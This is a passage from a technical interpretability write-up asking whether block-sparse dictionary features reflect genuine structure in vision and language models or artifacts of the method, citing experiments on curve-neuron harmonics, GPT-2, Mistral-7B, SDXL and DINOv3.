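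The block's output contains several harmonics of the angle. The second harmonic repeats every 180° and the third every 120°. A neuron that depends only on the second harmonic responds equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°. This would explain why earlier researchers found some families of curve neurons whose responses repeat every 180°.

The earlier test with artificial noise showed that the block didn't create these harmonics. Selection keeps the block active at every orientation, so its output is a linear function of its input and can't turn the first harmonic into the second or third. The second and third harmonics were also stronger in the network's original response, where they accounted for 25.9% and 16.8% of the variance, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% in the block.

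One angle determines all the harmonics, so they are statistically dependent, and it makes sense to keep them in one block. But if some neurons read only the second harmonic, the network can use parts of the block separately. Whether the block counts as one feature then depends on whether we group directions by how they vary together or by how later neurons use them.

### Do the blocks come from the network or from the method?

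A block dictionary always returns blocks, even when the data contain separate one-dimensional features. In the synthetic tests of *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a single block sometimes represented up to three line segments, although the segments were independent and there was no reason to group them.

The same study found a more systematic kind of merging when it used one block dictionary to compare two models. In synthetic data with some features exclusive to each model, a block often used some coordinates for a feature from the first model and the rest for an unrelated feature from the second. Reserving separate blocks for each model made this much rarer. A single latent can't easily merge features this way, because its one coefficient would have to describe both.

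Some blocks in language models could also combine several features. In GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi found a block for sports in which the names of sports, championships and awards form three separate clusters. A block in Mistral-7B represents cities and countries in distinct regions. These clusters might be parts of one broad feature, but separate features that share a topic would form similar clusters.

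Some measures also give larger blocks an advantage regardless of what the network contains. Fel and colleagues found that the best block for detecting an ImageNet class usually did better than the best single atom, and that the advantage grew with block size. For each block, they used labelled images to choose the direction that best separated the class from the others. A larger block offers more directions to choose from, so it could do better even if its atoms were unrelated.

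Interventions that change the position inside a block provide stronger evidence. In the image generator SDXL, Fel and colleagues set a block for pretzels to different values that occur in real activations. The images still showed pretzels, but the pretzels varied in shape, so the block's coordinates affect more than whether a pretzel appears. To show that these coordinates belong together, one would also have to compare the block with an equally large group of single latents chosen for the same concept.

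The evidence from larger vision models is mixed. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* reports that some blocks in DINOv3 and CLIP respond to the colour, position or orientation of shapes in synthetic images. On ImageNet photographs, however, most features were spread across several blocks, and removing blocks had a clear effect only when quite a few were removed together.

Blocks may suit language even less well. Fel and colleagues suspect that applying them directly to language or video would be a mistake, because features there may be hierarchical or change over time. If so, a block dictionary for a language model could reduce absorption but still divide the activations in ways that don't match the model's features.
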